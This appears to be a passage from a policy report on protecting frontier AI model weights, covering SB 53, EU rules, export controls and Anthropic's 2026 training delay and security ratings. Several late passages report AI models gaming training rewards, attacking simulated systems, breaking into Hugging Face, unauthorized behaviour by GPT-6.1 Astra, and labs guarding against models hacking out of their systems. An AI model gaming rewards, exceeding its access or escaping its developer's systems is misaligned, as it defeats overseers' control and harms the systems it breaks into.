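SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that promises less is less likely to violate its framework. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal documents separate from their broader policies. When OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May, it said its older framework still contained internal practices beyond what the law requires. There are innocent reasons for keeping the documents separate, such as different legal definitions of "catastrophic risk", but the separation also means that a court might not enforce the stricter one.

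For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. In the example at the start of this section, strong security would cost the developer $46 million a year more than the developer would gain from it. Even a certain fine of $1 million would not make the security worth buying, but a European fine could if the AI Office were reasonably likely to find the violation and punish it severely. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.

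Neither the European code nor SB 53 guarantees that the public learns of a theft. The European code gives developers five days to tell the AI Office about a serious breach, including the theft of weights. SB 53 requires them to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency that stole a model and quietly used it for research would cause neither for a long time, if ever. Requiring developers to report any theft of frontier weights to the government, in confidence, would burden them little and would show how common such thefts are.

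### Export controls

The US export rule came closest to regulating weights directly. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, mainly to control sales of AI chips. The rule also required licenses to send the unpublished weights of the most powerful models abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it burdensome and harmful to innovation.

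An export license requirement can stop a developer from placing its weights in a poorly guarded foreign data center. It does not prevent a hacker from stealing them from a building in Virginia, though it makes the theft an export offense too. The rule might have improved security mainly through its conditions for foreign data centers, which would have affected suppliers as well as developers.

In June 2026, the US government acted without a general rule when it ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable and Mythos models. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it tell a particular person that certain exports need a license. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan,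 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and the government lifted it after about three weeks. The order limited who could use the models but set no standard for protecting them.

### The debate in Washington

In April 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies how they manage insider threats, whether they could prevent Chinese thieves from stealing their models, and whether they tell the government when they detect a threat. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes questions to Amazon about how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many have privileged access to weights. The senators also asked what government help would be useful.

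The Ding case suggests why Khanna's later request for data on attempted thefts was more useful than questions about nationality. Full answers would show who attacks developers, how far the attackers get and whether the developers notice in time. They could also embarrass a company or help an attacker, so the most useful answers may have to stay confidential. In early December, Khanna held an unofficial "shadow hearing" on AI and cyber risks from competition with China. According to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026), he called on Congress to regulate and tax AI, though mostly to protect jobs.

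Helping developers improve their security has more support than compelling them to do so. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies should spend more on protecting AI companies from foreign spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), mostly about Chinese open-weight models, recommends sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. Government agencies could also vet a developer's staff or have their own hackers test its systems, which are services a company can't easily buy.

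Help doesn't solve the incentive problem, though, because a developer can decline any help that would slow it down. Anthropic favors having third parties decide which frontier developers must prove their models safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It has also proposed a "regulatory ladder", in which requirements rise with a model's capabilities until they resemble those for nuclear energy or finance. Other proposals for compulsory rules concern testing more than security. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei and Senator Mark Warner both called for mandatory safety tests in July.

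A common security standard could increase testing time more than one developer's effort could. In the earlier worked example, the extra testing time gained from security could vanish if rivals skipped the security and made delay more damaging for the developer. Most of that time would remain if rivals had to meet the same requirements. An American law can't bind Chinese competitors, so it would help most where the pressure to deploy comes from other American developers.

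### Cost, entrenchment and state control

Security has large fixed costs, which burden small companies more than Google. California and New York therefore exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But low revenue doesn't deter thieves, and a young company with a frontier model and a small security team could be the easiest target. Exempting it would recreate the problem of the unguarded rival. For security, a threshold based on what a model can do makes more sense, perhaps with public money for small companies above it.

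Some critics suspect that large developers want rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamper Chinese companies that publish their weights. Amodei denied it. A demanding security standard could also hamper any developer that publishes its weights, since it can't keep them secret. The European code avoids this by ending the security duty once a model's weights are public, and by exempting any model less capable than one that anyone can download. Neither provision addresses whether a dangerous model should be public.

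Government protection can also lead to government control. An agency that vets a developer's staff and guards its data centers would learn a great deal about its models, and might gain influence over who works on them and who uses them. The June letter to Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Congress could limit the danger by assigning security checks to independent inspectors who have no power over a model's use or release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious federal body to write the standard. It had no permanent leader in August 2026, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026).

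## Anthropic's 2026 training delay and the December security ratings

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team set a company-wide goal of hardening Anthropic's defenses, which took priority over other work, including some research. Anthropic later explained that its exposure had been growing faster than its defenses. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Its staff were also running autonomous AI agents on a scale that ordinary access controls couldn't handle, and it was adding infrastructure too fast for a security team of fixed size.

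About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, so a thief with one stolen password is less likely to reach the weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for an intruder already inside to send data out. OpenAI had a similar rule by July 2025, according to Babel's *FT*.

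When it described the April effort, Anthropic mentioned paused features but no delayed model. It disclosed a delay only in the autumn.

### One delay or two

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Among the risks to investors, the company wrote that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier base model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights and intellectual property. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the pause lasted more than a month. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), the company didn't say when the delay occurred, which model it affected or whether the release would slip.

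Amodei wrote in an essay on November 30 that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Amodei said the company would postpone it further if necessary.

Anthropic and Amodei may be describing two different delays. Anthropic described its delay in the past tense in October, before the month in which Amodei says training was due to start. Taken literally, the past tense means an earlier pause had already ended by October, perhaps one in the spring, when researchers left pre-training to work on security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported the same account from the prospectus on November 19, the day trading began.

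But there was probably only one delay, which Anthropic had decided on by late October and explained in late November, though nothing published so far rules out two. Both statements concern a new frontier model and give protection of the weights as a reason. A company can say it has delayed something as soon as it has moved the date, and six weeks is more than a month. The dates also fit one delay better. If Anthropic had decided on a second delay before selling its shares, it would have taken a serious legal risk by leaving it out of a prospectus that warned about such delays. If it decided afterwards, it did so within eleven days, in the month when training was due to begin.

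### How Anthropic used the time

By the time of the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. Amodei said more than 100 others were now moving too, including some senior team leaders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has about 5,300 employees, so this second group is about 2% of the staff, but surely a much larger share of the people who can train a frontier model.

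Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommended similar measures.

Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI tools were finding similar numbers across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret because he gave no breakdown by severity, and most of the issues may have had little to do with the model weights. A thief needs only one route to the weights, so the number of flaws that remain matters more than the number Anthropic has fixed. Attackers can also use AI to look for the same kinds of flaws.

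Anthropic is replacing outside software packages with its own versions, which Claude helps to write. The new code will have no unknown outside authors, but fewer people will have examined it than have examined a popular open-source package. Anthropic can't replace its largest suppliers this way. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, so many of its models will keep running in other companies' data centers.

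### Isolated networks and verified answers

In May, Anthropic still doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought someone might develop powerful AI. By October 19, it was running workloads in its new test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production.

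Anthropic gave no figures for the lost productivity, so nobody outside the company knows whether isolation would slow its researchers by 10% or by 60%. Those figures would help settle much of the dispute over strong security.

Anthropic is building more of its own data centers, so in October it added goals for their physical security, which the test environments had mostly left out. Its general security improvements are not due until July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The model that starts training in January could therefore be finished and in use inside the company before those improvements are complete.

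While building its prototype of inference verification, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic. This has already detected one extremely rare, harmless glitch, so it may also detect deliberate tampering. But Anthropic says the purpose is to confirm that nobody has altered the tokens. It hasn't said how much data a thief could still hide in answers that pass the check, so the 200-fold slowdown from the published experiments may not apply.

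### The December ratings

On December 4, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose summary ran in Daily Sabah, could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

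The rating is credible even though the sources are anonymous. SL3 security should stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. Gupta notes that Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against states using advanced methods. That admission alone would probably put Anthropic a little below SL3. Anthropic added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level. But if the assessments predate the new restricted clusters, they may understate how well Anthropic now protects its most sensitive models.

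A developer at this level can keep out most criminals, but not a capable state. Since the top cyber powers can run many routine operations a year, China would have a fair chance of success without making either company a top priority. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that there is no evidence that China has succeeded.

Two days before the report appeared, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A state that stole the models behind these discoveries might be able to repeat them. It might not even need the models, because a mathematical result can fit on a few pages and would get past a cap on outbound data as easily as a stolen research method would.

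Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats required more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry had to cooperate. According to ynet, its spokesperson also cited the delay of at least six weeks, the dozens of employees moved to security and the strict limits on its development computers. OpenAI did not respond at first, but later said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in these replies.

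The six-week delay does little to address the rating because it is too short to move up a level. RAND allows six to twelve months to put its SL3 controls in place, and SL4 requires much more. Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow model development. She thinks the companies need more government help, including classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to."

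### Why fear of theft led to a delay

Anthropic delayed training, which is the opposite of what it should have done if fear of theft pushes developers to deploy early. The simplest explanation is that thieves can't steal a model's weights before training produces them.

In the worked example, with a 20% monthly chance of theft, each month of testing has a cost of 5 and the developer tests for 1.4 months. Its total cost, including the remaining accident risk, is 16.9. If it postpones training by six weeks (also about 1.4 months) and spends the time on security, it has no new weights to lose during those weeks, so the postponement adds only the ordinary cost of delay, 1 a month or 1.4 in all. The developer breaks even if this cuts the monthly chance of theft from 20% to about 15.6%. It then also tests for longer, 1.8 months instead of 1.4.

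So a fear that makes a developer hurry once it has a model can make it wait before training one. This holds only if ordinary competition is mild. If losses to competitors are 8 a month instead of 1, the six weeks cost 11, while even a cut in the chance of theft to 2% saves only about 0.3. The formula leaves out the benefit of better security to models already in use and to all later ones, which could be large. (The numbers are as invented as before.)

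The trained models that Anthropic has held back are a harder test for the argument, because thieves can steal a trained model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the resulting "costly delays". Anthropic held the models back even though it knew that its defenses would not stop a determined state, so it evidently worried more about what the models might do than about losing them. This counts against any strong version of the argument, in which fear of theft outweighs everything else. A weaker version could still hold, since Anthropic might have held the models back longer, or tested them longer before its own staff used them, if it had trusted its security.

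Amodei announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during that time, once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A thief would not observe any waiting period, and could use a stolen copy for AI research while the developer was still waiting. At the worked example's 20% monthly chance of theft, the chance that the model is stolen during a 60- to 90-day wait is 36–49%. At a 2% monthly chance, it is 4–6%. A developer with weak security therefore has good reason to resist such a rule, and it makes sense to improve security before adopting one.

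### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic delayed the training partly because it feared theft, and its filing mentioned theft of weights and intellectual property. In the essay, Amodei gave a second aim, better alignment, meaning that the model should behave as people intend. Anthropic is improving its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Before adopting a major new training method, it now also checks whether the method would make a model harder to monitor.

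Anthropic had learned that faults in training can be hard to correct later. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. When researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, the model attacked simulated computer systems to complete its tasks. After this experience, Anthropic might have delayed its next model even if the weights had been perfectly secure.

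Some of the security work also has little to do with theft. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic said it had to guard against its own models hacking out of its systems as well as outsiders breaking in. Blocked outbound traffic and restricted clusters help with both. Fear that a model will escape gives a developer no reason to release it early, so we can learn little from security work done for that reason about how fear of theft affects developers.

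Anthropic may also have considered how the delay would look. Its shares had begun trading on November 19, eleven days before the essay, and a new public company benefits from looking careful. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. The delay may not have contributed to the rise, but it clearly didn't frighten investors much.

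The filing fits this explanation less well. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the filing is better evidence of a real delay than an essay is. Anthropic also presented its safety measures in the filing as a risk to revenue rather than a selling point. On thezvi's reading, the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. It could still have relabeled a delay that had other causes, such as a shortage of chips or a training run that wasn't ready. Outsiders can't easily check whether pre-training would otherwise have begun in November, though the independent evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

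### What six weeks cost

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial." He was comparing it with the few months that usually separate American developers. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest American rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

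METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that speed, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year earlier.

Anthropic depends heavily on keeping its models among the best. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, that none of the three main sellers has stayed ahead for long, and that freely downloadable models are about four months behind. It is unclear whether Anthropic had a lead to give up. In thezvi's judgment, it had struggled against OpenAI over the summer and then regained the best product, at least for the moment, with Claude Opus 5.5.

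However, the delay probably reduced Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks. A developer can keep improving its existing models while pre-training is postponed, and Anthropic kept releasing new versions throughout the autumn. It can also use the chips meant for the training run to serve customers or run experiments. The total time lost will also depend on whether the work done before January saves time later, for example by preventing another month-long freeze.

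### Critics, and what rivals did

In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called Anthropic's earlier pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He added that serious controls to prevent incidents still seemed to be missing. His complaint about ad hoc decisions could also apply to the delay in pre-training, because Anthropic chose its length, decides what counts as enough progress by January, and can change its mind.

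Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends acting alone as part of a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible, recruits cite it as their reason for joining, and competitors copy it to attract the same people. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and drawing others into that race, and that its idea of the top remains "woefully inadequate." He agrees with many of Amodei's proposals for legislation but doubts that required risk reports and tests would have much force, since a company could satisfy only the letter of the rules.

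There is some evidence that other developers copy Anthropic. OpenAI followed it in promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company, although thezvi thinks both companies have since given evaluators less access than promised. No other frontier developer appears to have publicly delayed a model to protect its weights, but the essay had been out for less than a week when the ratings appeared.

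OpenAI has slowed down over fears about what its models might do, rather than fears of theft. It paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face, and on September 28 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorized behavior by the model, KTVU reports. When OpenAI tightened security against theft in 2024 and 2025, the press reported no postponed model. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have held back a model to protect its weights from theft.

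Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough, because one careless company could put the public at risk even if the others followed good standards. His proposed law would require developers to assess security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block the training or the use if the risk was unacceptable.
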